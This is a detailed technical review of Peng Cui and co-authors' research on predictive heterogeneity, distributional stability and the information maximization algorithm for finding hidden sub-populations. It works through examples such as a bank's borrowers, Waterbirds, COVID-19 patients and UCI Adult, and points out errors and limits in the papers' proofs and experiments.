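# Peng Cui's work on predictive heterogeneity and stability across sub-populations

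## What problem are Cui and his co-authors trying to solve?

Peng Cui is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In a series of papers beginning in 2021, he and his co-authors, most often Jiashuo Liu and Bo Li, have studied datasets that mix several kinds of cases without labels to tell them apart. They work in machine learning, where a program uses past examples to fit a rule for predicting an outcome, and they have proposed two ways to measure this mixture. Predictive heterogeneity is how much better a program could predict the outcome if the data were first split into the right groups. Distributional stability measures how far the relation between inputs and outcome in the worst group above a chosen size departs from the overall pattern.

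### How a good average hides a bad model

Most models come from empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means choosing the model with the smallest average error over the training data. Suppose a bank has records on 2,000 past borrowers, 1,800 of them teachers and 200 of them estate agents. The records show whether each borrower had a high or low income and whether they defaulted, but not their occupation. Half of each profession has a high income. Among teachers, 5% of high earners and 25% of low earners defaulted. Among estate agents the pattern is reversed, with 40% of high earners and 10% of low earners defaulting, because a high income on the form usually means a boom year that is about to end.

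The bank sees only the pooled figures. Of 1,000 high earners, 85 defaulted (45 teachers and 40 agents), or 8.5%. Of 1,000 low earners, 235 defaulted, or 23.5%. Given only income, the best ERM can do is learn those two rates, which are about right for most customers. But for estate agents the pattern is reversed, so a bank that lends to high earners and rejects low earners will accept the agents with a 40% risk and reject the ones with a 10% risk. There are too few agents for this mistake to show up in the average error.

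Teachers and agents are sub-populations, meaning parts of the data, usually unlabelled, in which the relation between inputs and outcome may differ from that in the rest of the data. Cui and his co-authors call this relation the prediction mechanism and write it as Y|X, the distribution of the outcome Y given the inputs X.

If the bank then opens a branch in a town where half the applicants are estate agents, high earners there default at 22.5% and low earners at 17.5%, even though nobody behaves differently. The old model therefore ranks applicants the wrong way round. This is a Y|X-shift, a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs. An X-shift, a change only in which inputs occur, would happen if the bank instead expanded into a richer district with the old mix of occupations at each income level. It would get more high earners, but they would still default at 8.5% and low earners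 at 23.5%. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization means performance on data from a different distribution than the training data. The usual theory assumes that training and test data come from one distribution. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) say in *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, a survey from Cui's group, that real settings hardly ever meet this condition.

The bank's trouble arises because its data lack a column for occupation. With that column, the new branch would present only an X-shift. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2023) make the same link in *Modeling and Exploiting Data Heterogeneity under Distribution Shifts*, a conference tutorial that Cui co-presented. They expect Y|X-shifts wherever unobserved factors matter, and they do not expect a single model to do well on both sides of such a shift. Their example is the average rent of a one-bedroom flat, which is $3,075 in Manhattan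 and $1,050 in Pittsburgh. The problem is less severe for photographs, since a picture usually contains everything needed to label it. For tabular data, the tutorial reports a benchmark in which performance dropped markedly on 169 pairs of training and target data, and a Y|X-shift was the main cause in 80% of them. The researchers had selected the settings in that benchmark, and the older tabular benchmarks they examined contained mostly X-shifts, so 80% is not the share to expect in an arbitrary dataset.

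A spurious feature is an input that predicts the outcome in some groups but, in others, either doesn't predict it or predicts it with the opposite sign. In the tutorial's example from the pandemic, some models for reading chest scans relied on the font that certain hospitals used to label their images. The font predicted COVID risk because some of those hospitals had more serious caseloads. Income in the invented bank also fits the definition, even though it is useful within either occupation.

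### Two remedies and what they need

Invariant learning trains a model to rely only on relations that hold in every environment. An environment is a group of data, such as one hospital, year or occupation, used to compare prediction mechanisms. The best-known method is invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019. The model turns the inputs into a representation Φ(X), which is invariant if the same representation implies the same expected outcome in any two environments e₁ and e₂: E[Y | Φ(X), e₁] = E[Y | Φ(X), e₂]. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel explain in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) that the practical version of IRM adds a penalty to each environment's error, and that this penalty grows when scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the error there. Computing the penalty requires environment labels, which may be private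 or hard to obtain. The proof that IRM finds an invariant predictor also holds only under restrictive conditions, such as linear data and access to many environments.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) does without the search for a constant relation and prepares for the worst case instead. It picks the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of max over Q of E_Q[loss(θ)], with D(Q, P) ≤ ε,

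where P is the training distribution, Q a distribution near it, D a measure of distance and ε the permitted radius. For the bank, the set of Qs might contain every mix of customers with up to 50% estate agents. The difficulty lies in choosing the set. If it is too small, it leaves out the shift that actually arrives; if it is too large, the model guards against populations that will never exist and predicts timidly for the real one. GroupDRO, a variant that minimizes the error of the worst group, avoids the choice of radius but brings back the need for group labels.

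Neither approach has a strong record. In a comparison on image data by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, IRM and GroupDRO did not improve on ERM, and later tests on tabular data found no significant advantage for DRO. In *Data Heterogeneity Modeling for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Liu and Cui (2025) attribute these results to unchecked assumptions about the data. But the benchmarks establish only that the methods did not perform better, and poor optimization or model selection could produce the same results.

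### Guessing the groups

Creager and colleagues proposed an algorithm, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), to supply environment labels when they are missing. They train an ordinary ERM model, freeze it, and look for the split of examples into two environments that maximizes the frozen model's IRM penalty. Then they train a new, invariant model on those two environments. Their main example is Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds on land. EIIL puts most of the matching pictures in one environment and most of the mismatched ones in the other, which exposes the background as an unreliable cue. Accuracy on the worst group rises by 18% relative to standard training. The method depends on the frozen model's mistakes. Its guarantee is strongest when that model relies only on the spurious feature, and no longer holds when the model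 uses a mixture of good and bad features.

In *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) presented the Cui group's own answer, a method called HRM that alternates between grouping examples and learning from the groups. HRM starts by assuming that every feature may have an unstable relation to the outcome. It clusters the examples by how the outcome relates to these features, treats the clusters as environments, and selects the features whose relation to the outcome stays the same across them. It then repeats the clustering using only the features it rejected. The researchers hope that identifying the unstable features more accurately will produce clusters that differ more sharply, and that these clusters will then make the unstable features easier to identify.

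The paper also gives an example of why even labelled environments can fall short. Photographs of cats and dogs come in two batches. In both, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass, while a photographer's signature appears mostly with cats in one batch and mostly with dogs in the other. Comparing the batches reveals that the signature is spurious, but not that the background is, because the background predicts the animal equally well in both. Revealing that would take a finer split that separates out the cats on grass and the dogs in water.

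HRM keeps some input columns and discards others, which makes little sense for images, because no particular pixel always shows the background. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021; conference version titled *Integrated Latent Heterogeneity and Invariance Learning in Kernel Space*) therefore adapts the procedure to work with the gradients of a neural network's output with respect to its weights. The method, KerHRM, relies on a theory in which training the network amounts to linear regression on those gradients. It compresses the gradients into a few components, finds an invariant direction among them, and steers the network's training toward that direction. It then removes the direction from the similarity measure used for clustering, so that the next clusters form around whatever still varies.

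The KerHRM paper criticizes EIIL for depending on the initial biased model and for training its two stages separately. Creager and colleagues had tried training both stages together and saw no benefit. HRM does train its stages jointly, but it still has problems. On the page that hosts its code, Liu warns that the clustering may not converge, that another round sometimes makes the result worse, and that the settings need careful tuning for each task.

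*ZIN*, a NeurIPS 2022 paper by Lin, Zhu, Cui and colleagues, raises a deeper objection by proving that inputs and outcomes alone cannot reveal which features are invariant. The counter-example uses two yes/no features, A and B. In one world, A agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while B agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In a second world, B agrees 85% of the time in both environments, while A agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Pooling the two environments in equal parts yields exactly the same data in both worlds, so no algorithm can tell from the pooled data which feature is invariant.

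They tested this with coloured handwritten digits. When shape was the invariant feature, EIIL reached 67.2% accuracy on shifted test data, against 14.5% for ERM. In a version where colour was invariant, EIIL fell to 17.8% and ERM scored 80.1%. IRM, which had the true environment labels, scored 66.4% on the first version and 84.7% on the second. So EIIL's success on the familiar first version owed a good deal to a built-in preference that happened to suit that version. Lin and colleagues conclude that such methods need either extra information, such as the time or place of each observation, or an open statement of their built-in preferences.

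### The missing definition

In the extended paper *Predictive Heterogeneity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) object that earlier work used heterogeneous data without a precise definition of heterogeneity or a sound way to quantify it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) are blunter in the published stability paper, *Enhancing Distributional Stability among Sub-populations*. They write that the character of inferred groups, or pseudo-environments, and the degree of invariance these groups permit remain "unclear and inadequately justified". They name HRM alongside EIIL, so they are criticizing their own earlier work too.

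The complaint is a little too sweeping, since both EIIL and HRM came with theorems about when they succeed, but the problem is real. Creager and colleagues analyse a simplified version of their search that sorts examples into bins by the frozen model's confidence. Within a bin, the largest violation of invariance comes from putting all the positive outcomes in one environment and all the negative ones in the other. Any dataset with ordinary noise can be split this way, whether or not it contains real groups. If a procedure always returns two environments, a user cannot learn from its output alone that there were no real groups to find. A measure based on the best possible split needs a safeguard against the same problem.

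Cui and his co-authors say the problem matters for reliability and fairness where errors have serious consequences. The extended 2023 paper cites hundreds of AI systems that failed to detect or forecast COVID-19 from chest images, and credit systems biased against certain demographic groups. Liu and Cui also cite an algorithm for allocating care in US hospitals that disadvantaged Black patients. The papers use these cases as motivation and do not trace each failure to a hidden sub-population. The concern in the stability paper is more specific. A model may be invariant across the few environments its developers had, but neither they nor its users can know how badly that invariance fails in other environments.

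### From 2022 to 2025

The stability work appeared first, in a June 2022 preprint by Liu, Wu and colleagues titled *Distributionally Invariant Learning*. The preprint uses the term "distributional invariance" and proposes two algorithms, DIL-MMD and DIL-KL. The version published in 2024 at AISTATS, a statistics and machine learning conference, replaces the term with "distributional stability" and the algorithms with a single method, stable risk minimization. Between the two versions, Zheyan Shen left the author list, and Xiaoyu Wu and Yang Zheng of Huawei joined it. Both versions share the central idea of giving up on strict invariance across all conceivable environments and instead examining sub-populations within the training data down to a set size. In the 2022 abstract, Liu, Wu and colleagues also warn that inferring environments could itself destroy the invariance one hopes to find.

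Liu, Wu and colleagues then presented their work on predictive heterogeneity in *Measure the Predictive Heterogeneity* at ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference. The extended version is dated 1 April 2023. Liu is the first author of every paper in this sequence. Cui is the corresponding author of HRM and the extended 2023 paper, so he is the contact for the work, but this doesn't show who contributed which idea.

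HRM assumed that some invariant relation exists and tried to find it. By 11 December 2023, the speakers at the NeurIPS tutorial were warning that such assumptions usually go unchecked, and urging researchers to study the shifts in each application before choosing a method. Liu and Cui go further in their August 2025 survey for KDD, a data mining conference, by calling for attention to heterogeneity at every stage from data collection to deployment. They advise against assuming invariance at all where the groups in a dataset follow different mechanisms.

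## How is predictive heterogeneity defined and estimated?

The definition of predictive heterogeneity builds on mutual information, which measures how much knowing the inputs X reduces uncertainty about the outcome Y:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Here H is entropy, the average surprise at the outcome, where an outcome of probability p has a surprise of −log p. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the invented bank, someone who knows only that 16% of borrowers default has 0.440 nats of uncertainty about each borrower. Knowing the borrower's income lowers this to 0.418, so income provides about 0.022 nats of information about default.

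### From mutual information to the best split

A real predictor may be unable to use all of this information. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of intercepting an opponent's coded messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from them.

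Xu and colleagues therefore limit the predictor to a set of models V, the predictive family, which might contain all straight-line models. Each model f gives a probability distribution for Y, either from an input x or from no input at all (∅). The family's uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that its models can reach, and V-information is the amount by which the inputs lower it:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

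H_V(Y|∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[∅](y)]

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

V-information is never negative, because the model family V must include models that ignore the input. It equals mutual information if V contains every possible model. For linear models that predict with a fixed Gaussian variance of ½, it equals the variance in Y that the regression explains. Unlike mutual information, it can increase when the inputs are processed, for instance by decoding messages. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that it is also asymmetric, so X may be more useful for predicting Y than Y is for predicting X.

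Liu and colleagues extend V-information to data with a group variable E. They choose the best model in V separately for each group and average the results by group size:

H_V(Y|X,E) = Σₑ P(E=e) · inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y) | E=e].

They define H_V(Y|∅,E) in the same way, and the difference between the two is the conditional V-information I_V(X→Y|E). *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) uses a different conditional V-information, in which one model takes the third variable as an extra input. Fitting separate models matters here because a single linear model could use such an input to move its line up or down, but not to reverse its slope.

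Predictive heterogeneity is then the difference between the best split and no split:

PH = sup over E in ℰ of I_V(X→Y|E) − I_V(X→Y).

ℰ is the set of permitted splits, and "sup" means the largest value, or the limit if no split attains it. A split may be probabilistic and may depend on Y as well as X.

Suppose that half the data follow Y = X + noise and half follow Y = −X + noise, where X has mean 0 and variance 1 and the noise is independent of X. The family contains straight lines with unit-variance Gaussian predictions, for which average surprise is a constant plus half the mean squared error. The best single line through the pooled data is flat, so the pooled V-information is 0. Fitting a separate line to each group lowers the mean squared error by 1, the variance of X, which is a gain of 0.5 nats. Predictive heterogeneity is therefore at least 0.5 nats here. It may be higher, because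 it is defined by the best split, which need not be the true one.

In the bank example, separating teachers from estate agents doubles the information income gives about default, from 0.022 to 0.044 nats. Putting all the defaulters in one group and everyone else in the other gains nothing, because each group's outcome is then certain without looking at income. The simplified EIIL search had no safeguard against this kind of split.

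### When the measure is large

Liu and colleagues prove that predictive heterogeneity never decreases as ℰ gets larger, and that it is never negative if ℰ includes at least one split unrelated to X and Y. For discrete Y, it can't exceed H_V(Y|X), the uncertainty about Y that remains when one model is used for the whole population.

They also work out what the measure depends on when selection bias creates a spurious feature. In their set-up S is a stable input and Z a spurious one, and the hidden group E* controls how Z relates to the outcome:

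Y = βS + f(S) + noise

Z = r(E*)·f(S) + σ(E*)·noise.

A linear model can't represent the curved part f(S), which has no correlation with S. It can partly recover f(S) from Z, but the right coefficient depends on r, which differs among groups. For linear models with unit-variance predictions, the theorem gives

PH ≈ E[f²] · (Var(r)·E[f²] + E[σ²]) / (E[r²]·E[f²] + E[σ²]).

When Z contains little noise, the fraction is close to Var(r)/E[r²]. The measure therefore grows as the spurious relation varies more among groups, and as the linear model misses more of the stable relation. If r is +1 in one group and −1 in the other, Var(r)/E[r²] rises from 0.64 when one group is four times as large as the other to 1 when they are the same size. In a simulation with the same range of relative group sizes, the estimates also rose and stayed close to the formula.

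The formula is too large by a factor of two, however, because the published proof drops a factor of ½ in its last step. With equal groups, r = ±1, no noise in Z and E[f²] = 1, the formula gives 1. This case is the two-line example with Z in place of X, where the true split gains 0.5. The formula is correct in units of squared error, which would explain why the simulated estimates matched it. The mistake doesn't change what makes the measure grow.

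A companion theorem covers the case where the outcome influences a feature, as a disease influences its symptoms. Its formula adds the variance of the outcome's noise to E[f²]. The measure can then be positive even if the stable relation is perfectly linear, because the feature carries information about the noise.

### The information maximization algorithm

The information maximization (IM) algorithm searches for the best split into K groups. It gives data point i a weight wᵢⱼ for each group j, which stands for the probability that the point belongs there. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1 for each point. IM fits one model fⱼ per group, counting each point according to its weight, and looks for the weights that minimize

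(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · loss(fⱼ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + U(W, Y).

For regression, the loss is squared error and U is the variance of the average outcome among groups. Without U, the algorithm could reduce the error by putting high outcomes in one group and low outcomes in another. U adds back the part of the variance that this grouping explains without X. For classification, the loss is cross-entropy, the average negative log of the probability assigned to the correct label, and U is minus the average entropy of the labels within groups. In the bank example, keeping everyone together scores −0.022, separating the occupations scores −0.044, and separating defaulters from the rest scores 0, the worst of the three.

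Each update has to account for how changing a weight also changes the fitted models. Tracing this effect through the whole training run would take a lot of computation, so IM traces it through only one training step. It moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the objective, then projects them onto the nearest set of valid weights. Liu and colleagues prove that the minimum of the objective corresponds to the largest gain in the sample for the chosen K, but they don't prove that the gradient steps reach this minimum.

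Expectation maximization (EM), the standard method for fitting mixtures, also alternates between assigning points and fitting models. But EM maximizes the likelihood of the data, so it can favor a split that explains Y even if X contributes nothing. Liu and colleagues add that EM can't minimize their objective efficiently because of U. This term depends on whole-group averages or entropies, so the best weight for one point depends on the weights of the others.

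The user must choose K. In the ICLR paper, Liu and colleagues suggest raising K until the measured gain starts to level off. Another option is to compare the fitted models, since two very similar ones may mean that the algorithm has split one group in two. The parameters of deep networks are hard to compare, so for these they propose checking how well each group's model predicts the other groups. They leave a detailed analysis to future work.

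### Splits that exploit noise

The term U cancels the gain from sorting points by outcome alone, but a split can also sort them by X and Y together. A few hand calculations, which are not in the papers, show the consequences.

A split can make data with only one mechanism look as if it had two. In one example, Y = X + e, where X and e are independent standard normal variables. Group 1 contains the points where X and e have the same sign, and group 2 contains the rest. In group 1 the noise exaggerates the effect of X, so the best-fitting line has a slope of 1 + 2/π, or about 1.64. In group 2 the noise reduces that effect, and the slope is about 0.36. Splitting the data lowers the mean squared error from 1 to 1 − (2/π)², or about 0.595. U is 0 because Y averages 0 in both groups. The split gains 0.20 nats.

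Classification has the same weakness. Suppose the bank lends only to teachers, and one group contains the high earners who repaid and the low earners who defaulted, while the other contains everyone else. Within each group, income predicts default perfectly, and the split gains 0.36 nats even though the borrowers all follow one mechanism. With the original mix of borrowers, the same kind of split gains 0.41 nats, about 18 times as much as separating teachers from estate agents. An algorithm that found the true maximum would therefore not split the borrowers by occupation.

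Liu and colleagues prove that the measure is 0 for data with one linear mechanism, one input and two groups. But they allow only splits that leave X independent of the noise within each group, which rules out the example above. They argue that exploiting the noise would be unrealistic because it is unknown in ordinary prediction tasks. That is true for new cases, but during training the algorithm has the outcomes and can compute each point's distance from the fitted line. IM also doesn't restrict the weights to the permitted splits.

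The paper also reports a simulation of this one-mechanism case, in which IM's estimate approaches 0 as the sample grows. An unrestricted search that found the best split could not produce this result, because splitting by the sign of X·e is possible at any sample size and, in large samples, lowers the squared error by about 40% of the noise variance. Unless the simulation restricted the splits, the search must have failed to find the maximum. That may be useful, but it is a property of the search, so the simulation does not show that the measure ignores noise.

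In their 2025 survey, Liu and Cui take a large gain in predictive power from splitting a dataset as a sign of diverse mechanisms. The teachers-only bank is a counter-example, since it shows a large gain without diverse mechanisms. Cluster analysis has the same problem, and Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues review several remedies in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026). One is to run the whole procedure on synthetic data with a single group and use the result as a baseline. For IM, this would mean simulating outcomes from one fitted model and checking whether splitting the real data produces a larger gain than splitting the simulated data.

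For nonlinear relations, Liu and colleagues also state that predictive heterogeneity is at most πσ² if Y is a function of X plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and the family contains that function and has a learnable variance. The proof relies on predictive heterogeneity never exceeding H_V(Y|X). The ICLR paper states this property for any Y. The extended version restricts it to discrete Y but keeps the theorem for continuous Y. The restriction matters because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1, so surprise can be negative when Y is continuous.

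With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the stated limit is about 0.03 nats. Splitting the data by the sign of the noise leaves each half with only 36% of the original noise variance, and a model with an intercept and a learnable variance can use this reduction. If the underlying function has variance 1, the split gains about 0.50 nats after a tiny deduction for the difference in average outcome. Cutting the noise into more slices raises the gain without limit. Fixing the variance, as IM does for regression, avoids this failure because at unit variance the gain can't exceed σ²/2.

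### Does the estimate settle down with more data?

Xu and colleagues show that an estimate of V-information from N data points is close to the true value if the family V is simple enough. They measure the family's complexity by its Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well a set of functions can match random plus and minus signs. For many families, this complexity shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as N grows.

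Liu and colleagues adapt this result to predictive heterogeneity. If log f always lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2(K+1)δ the error is at most

4(K+1)·R_N + 2(K+1)·B·√(2 log(1/δ)/N),

where R_N is the Rademacher complexity. They take R_N to shrink like 1/√N as well. But their set of functions covers more than the models in V. It contains every product of log f and an assignment probability, for every possible assignment of points to groups. If no two data points are identical, some assignment gives weight 1 to exactly those points where the random sign matches the sign of log f, and 0 to the rest. R_N therefore never falls below half the average size of log f, however large the sample. With two groups, the bound stays above six times that average, which makes it useless.

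The guarantee holds for data with few distinct combinations of input and outcome, such as the bank's four. The proof has a gap for continuous data, but the estimates may still converge. Once the models and group averages are fixed, the best assignment follows a simple rule, so a proof that counts only the models and averages may be possible. Even then, the estimate would converge to a value that includes the gains from noise.

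Testing on fresh data would normally expose some of this overfitting. According to *Data Checklist* (2024), researchers usually train neural networks on one set of data and estimate V-information on another. With IM, they would first have to use each fresh point's outcome to assign it to a group.

### Groups that need the answer first

The same difficulty affects any new prediction. In the two-line example, a new case with X = 1 probably has an outcome near 1 or near −1, depending on its group. X has the same distribution in both groups, so it can't be used to infer the group, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is still 0, as it was before the split. The gain of 0.5 nats describes the existing data but can't improve this prediction.

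Bi and colleagues say that a subgroup analysis should state how a future unit would be assigned to a subgroup. Methods that define groups by inputs alone meet this requirement. In *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (2026), for example, a subgroup is a region of the input space, so a new case's inputs determine whether it belongs. But such a rule couldn't separate the two lines. Liu and colleagues defend their own method on related grounds, arguing that subgroup discovery leaves one common Y|X in place, whereas they are looking for differences in Y|X itself.

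For data with several mechanisms, Liu and Cui recommend either adding features or using more than one model. In the two-line example, a user with two models still couldn't tell which one applies to a new case. Adding a feature that identifies the group, like the bank's missing occupation column, would solve this problem.

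## Do the discovered groups help with fairness and with new data?

A large gain from splitting a dataset can come from noise as well as from real differences in mechanism, so the groups that IM finds need checking against something outside the algorithm. Liu and colleagues knew which grouping they hoped to recover in two of their examples, but had to interpret the groups IM found in two others.

### Crops and birds

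One dataset covers places around the world that grow wheat or rice. The task is to predict each place's crop yield from its longitude, its latitude and a summary of its 2018 weather, including temperature, humidity, wind speed and the number of rainy days. Weather affects the two crops differently, but the inputs don't include which crop a place grows. Liu and colleagues ran IM with a neural network and two groups, then compared a map of the groups with a map of the actual crops. The maps look much alike but differ in areas such as the Tibetan Plateau, which the researchers attribute to missing inputs such as altitude and population density.

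It is hard to say how good the match is, because they give no score for it. Wheat and rice also grow in different climates, so a method that sorted places by weather and location alone, without using yield, might produce a similar map. The crop experiment does not include this comparison.

The Waterbirds pictures are a cleaner test because the link between bird and background is known. Liu and colleagues again used IM to find two groups, and displayed 50 random pictures of each kind of bird from each group. In one group most landbirds are on land and most waterbirds are on water, while in the other most of the pairings are reversed. They were hoping for this split, though the evidence is again visual. EIIL finds much the same split, so the result doesn't distinguish the two methods.

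### Three groups of COVID-19 patients

The medical example has no known correct grouping. It uses records of 6,882 COVID-positive patients in Brazil from 27 February to 4 May 2020 to predict death from symptoms, existing illnesses and demographic details. Liu and colleagues tried two to six groups with linear models and kept three, which gave the largest measured gain. When they allowed more, the number of groups fell back to three. An exact search could never do worse with four groups than with three, because it could leave one empty, so the number three partly reflects how their search works.

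Among the patients who died, the first group were mostly over 70 and often had kidney, liver or neurological disease. The second group were around 60 and had fewer existing illnesses. The third group were middle-aged and had more vomiting and diarrhoea. The researchers fitted a logistic regression in each group and listed the six features with the largest coefficients. The lists for the two older groups and for the whole dataset consist of blood oxygen and existing illnesses. The third group's list is fever, cough, kidney disease, vomiting, shortness of breath and diarrhoea.

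They conclude that IM can uncover risk factors that an overall analysis misses, and warn that doctors may underestimate the danger to younger patients who have severe symptoms but no underlying disease. They support this with several studies that link gut symptoms to severe COVID-19. The largest they describe covered 29,393 patients from Chinese cities outside Wuhan. It found a higher risk of death in patients with gut symptoms and fever, but also in patients with fever alone. They add that domain experts helped confirm the risk factors, but don't describe what the experts examined. Kidney disease ranks third in the group they describe as having no underlying diseases, which fits poorly with that description.

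A deeper problem is that IM used the deaths to form the groups. Suppose that 500 patients vomit and 500 don't, and that 100 in each half die, so vomiting carries no extra risk. One group could contain 80 of the vomiting patients who died, 20 of the non-vomiting patients who died, and 200 survivors of each kind. In this group, 29% of vomiting patients died, against 9% of the rest. Among the remaining patients the figures are reversed, and vomiting looks protective. Both groups have the same overall death rate, so this split would score well on IM's objective even though vomiting doesn't help predict who will die.

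A large coefficient within such a group is therefore weak evidence of a risk factor. The vomiting result could still be real. To test it, researchers could define a middle-aged group by age alone and estimate the effect of vomiting in patients whose data IM had not used.

### What the fairness claim rests on

The UCI Adult dataset comes from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. With linear models and two groups, IM separated people mainly by capital gain. The model for people with high gains relied mostly on capital gain, which Liu and colleagues consider fair. The model for people with low gains also gave weight to sex and marital status, which Liu and colleagues read as a sign of potential discrimination against that group.

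The coefficients don't fully support that reading. If almost everyone in a group has little capital gain, a model can't use that column to tell them apart and has to use others. The weight on sex shows that sex helped predict income among these people after accounting for the other columns, but it doesn't show why.

The researchers propose two fairness applications. A developer could look for the features that produce the most heterogeneity and avoid the effects of any sensitive ones. An auditor could compare a model's performance across the discovered groups. They present these as possibilities and report neither a standard fairness measure nor an experiment that reduces unfairness.

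The audit could easily mislead. In the teachers-only bank, one group could again contain the high earners who repaid and the low earners who defaulted. A model that predicts repayment for everyone is right for 79% of this group and 94% of the remaining teachers. This gap comes from sorting people by their outcomes, and nobody could single out either group for worse treatment. Passing the audit would not prove much either, because a model could perform equally well in both discovered groups and still treat men and women differently.

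Cui's group later made a closer connection to fairness. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, start from calibration, which means that among all cases given a predicted risk of, say, 8.5%, the outcome occurs in 8.5%. The bank's original model meets this standard for its high earners as a whole, but fails it for estate agents, 40% of whom default. Multicalibration demands calibration within every group in a chosen collection:

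E[(Y − f(X))·h(X) | f(X)] = 0 for every grouping function h.

In the simplest case, h is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. Wu and colleagues let h depend on the outcome as well as the inputs. They choose weights that make the pooled data resemble one environment at a time, and prove that a predictor calibrated under all these weights is also invariant across the environments. They also show that if h is the outcome itself, only a predictor that always equals the outcome satisfies the condition, and noise makes that impossible. So if groups can depend on the outcome in any way, there may be no useful predictor that satisfies the condition.

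Their training method alternates between correcting the predictions with these weights and fitting the model to the corrected values. The main experiments measure prediction on new data and don't test fairness directly, and none of the groups they use came from IM. On US income data, with occupations as labelled environments, the method's error is 0.428, against 0.487 for ERM and 0.455 for the best rival. On satellite estimates of poverty, its worst correlation across urban and rural areas is 0.50, against 0.48 for ERM, a difference well within the uncertainty of 0.07. A third dataset, on ships' power consumption, has no environment labels, so the method gives more weight to examples that an earlier model predicted badly, and error falls from 1.92 to 1.61.

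*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) studies how a model's decisions change when the share of a protected group in the population changes. Despite its title, the paper has no link to Cui's work, and none of its 35 references are to it. If a model approves 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall approval rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from none of the population to all of it. This 40-point drop is the demographic parity gap, a standard measure of unfairness. If a model has no gap, its approval rate stays the same for any mix of the two groups.

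This approach requires the protected attribute to be known during training, whereas Cui and his co-authors look for hidden groups in which Y|X differs. Taturyan and colleagues test fairness directly by measuring gaps in approval rates and in true positive rates on Adult, on the criminal justice dataset COMPAS and on newer census data, where they train in California and test in 11 other states. Their method keeps approval rates closest to a chosen target as the population changes. On Adult, reducing the gap in approval rates lowers its accuracy more than it lowers that of rival methods. A similar test of IM on Adult would be straightforward, because the dataset records sex and race.

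### Simulated data and coloured digits

Liu and colleagues do report a quantitative comparison for OOD generalization. Their main simulation has five stable features, four irrelevant ones and one spurious feature. The outcome depends on the stable features partly through a product of three of them, which a linear model can't represent. The spurious feature rises with the outcome in 80% of the 10,000 training points and falls in the other 20%. The sign of a number r gives the direction of this relation, and a larger absolute value means less noise.

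IM only supplies groups, so another method has to use them. Balancing gives the groups equal total weight in training. IRM and a related method, inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA), treat them as environments. For comparison, the researchers also tried k-means, a standard clustering method that uses only the inputs. The table gives mean squared error for the simulation, averaged over 10 runs, and accuracy for a second test on coloured digits.

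| Method | Majority error (r = 1.9) | Minority error (r = −1.9) | Error at r = −2.7 | Digits, training accuracy | Digits, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.255 | 0.740 | 0.737 | 0.998 | 0.406 |
| EIIL | 0.164 | 1.428 | 1.431 | 0.812 | 0.610 |
| k-means + balancing | 0.231 | 0.847 | 0.845 | 0.999 | 0.328 |
| IM + balancing | 0.403 | 0.423 | 0.416 | 0.749 | 0.692 |
| IM + IRM | 0.391 | 0.432 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.727 |
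| IM + IGA | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.417 | 0.759 | 0.713 |

With IM's groups, the error is nearly the same for the majority and the minority. K-means doesn't help, because the majority and minority differ in how the spurious feature relates to the outcome. EIIL makes matters worse, with low error for the majority and very high error for the minority, which suggests that its final model relies on the spurious feature even more than ERM does.

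However, balancing raises the majority error from 0.255 to 0.403, so on data with the original 80/20 mix the average error would be about 0.41, against 0.35 for ERM. By these figures, balancing lowers the average error only if the minority makes up more than about 32% of the new data. A bank that expects its mix of customers to stay the same would do better with ERM.

A further simulation tests the choice of K. The data has four groups, one of 8,000 points and three of 1,000 points each, and the spurious relation differs in every group. Performance drops when K is below four but stays better than ERM's. Setting K above four makes little difference.

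The digits test uses Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The model must separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but 20% of the labels are deliberately wrong. Colour matches the given label in 85% of the training images and in none of the test images. Because of the wrong labels, a model that uses only shape could score at most 0.80. IM with IRM scored 0.727, which is fairly close to that limit.

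ERM's score of 0.406 is a less informative baseline than it looks, because the model must have memorized individual training images, including wrongly labelled ones. Its training accuracy is 99.8%, whereas no rule based only on digit shape and colour could exceed about 85% on these labels. Some of IM's advantage may therefore come from less memorization, and a baseline with stronger regularization would have helped to separate this from the effect of the discovered groups. The comparison also lacks a version of balancing or IRM that uses the true groups, which would show how much accuracy IM loses by inferring them.

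In each of these tests, the data shifts toward a pattern already present in the training data. The reversed relation appears in 20% of the training points in the main simulation and 15% of the digits, and in the four-group simulation, 1,000 of the 11,000 training points came from the test group. The supposedly stronger shifts in the main simulation add no difficulty, since ERM's error is 0.740 at r = −1.9 and 0.737 at r = −2.7. The experiments support the useful but limited claim that IM can find a hidden minority and prepare a model for future data in which that minority is common.

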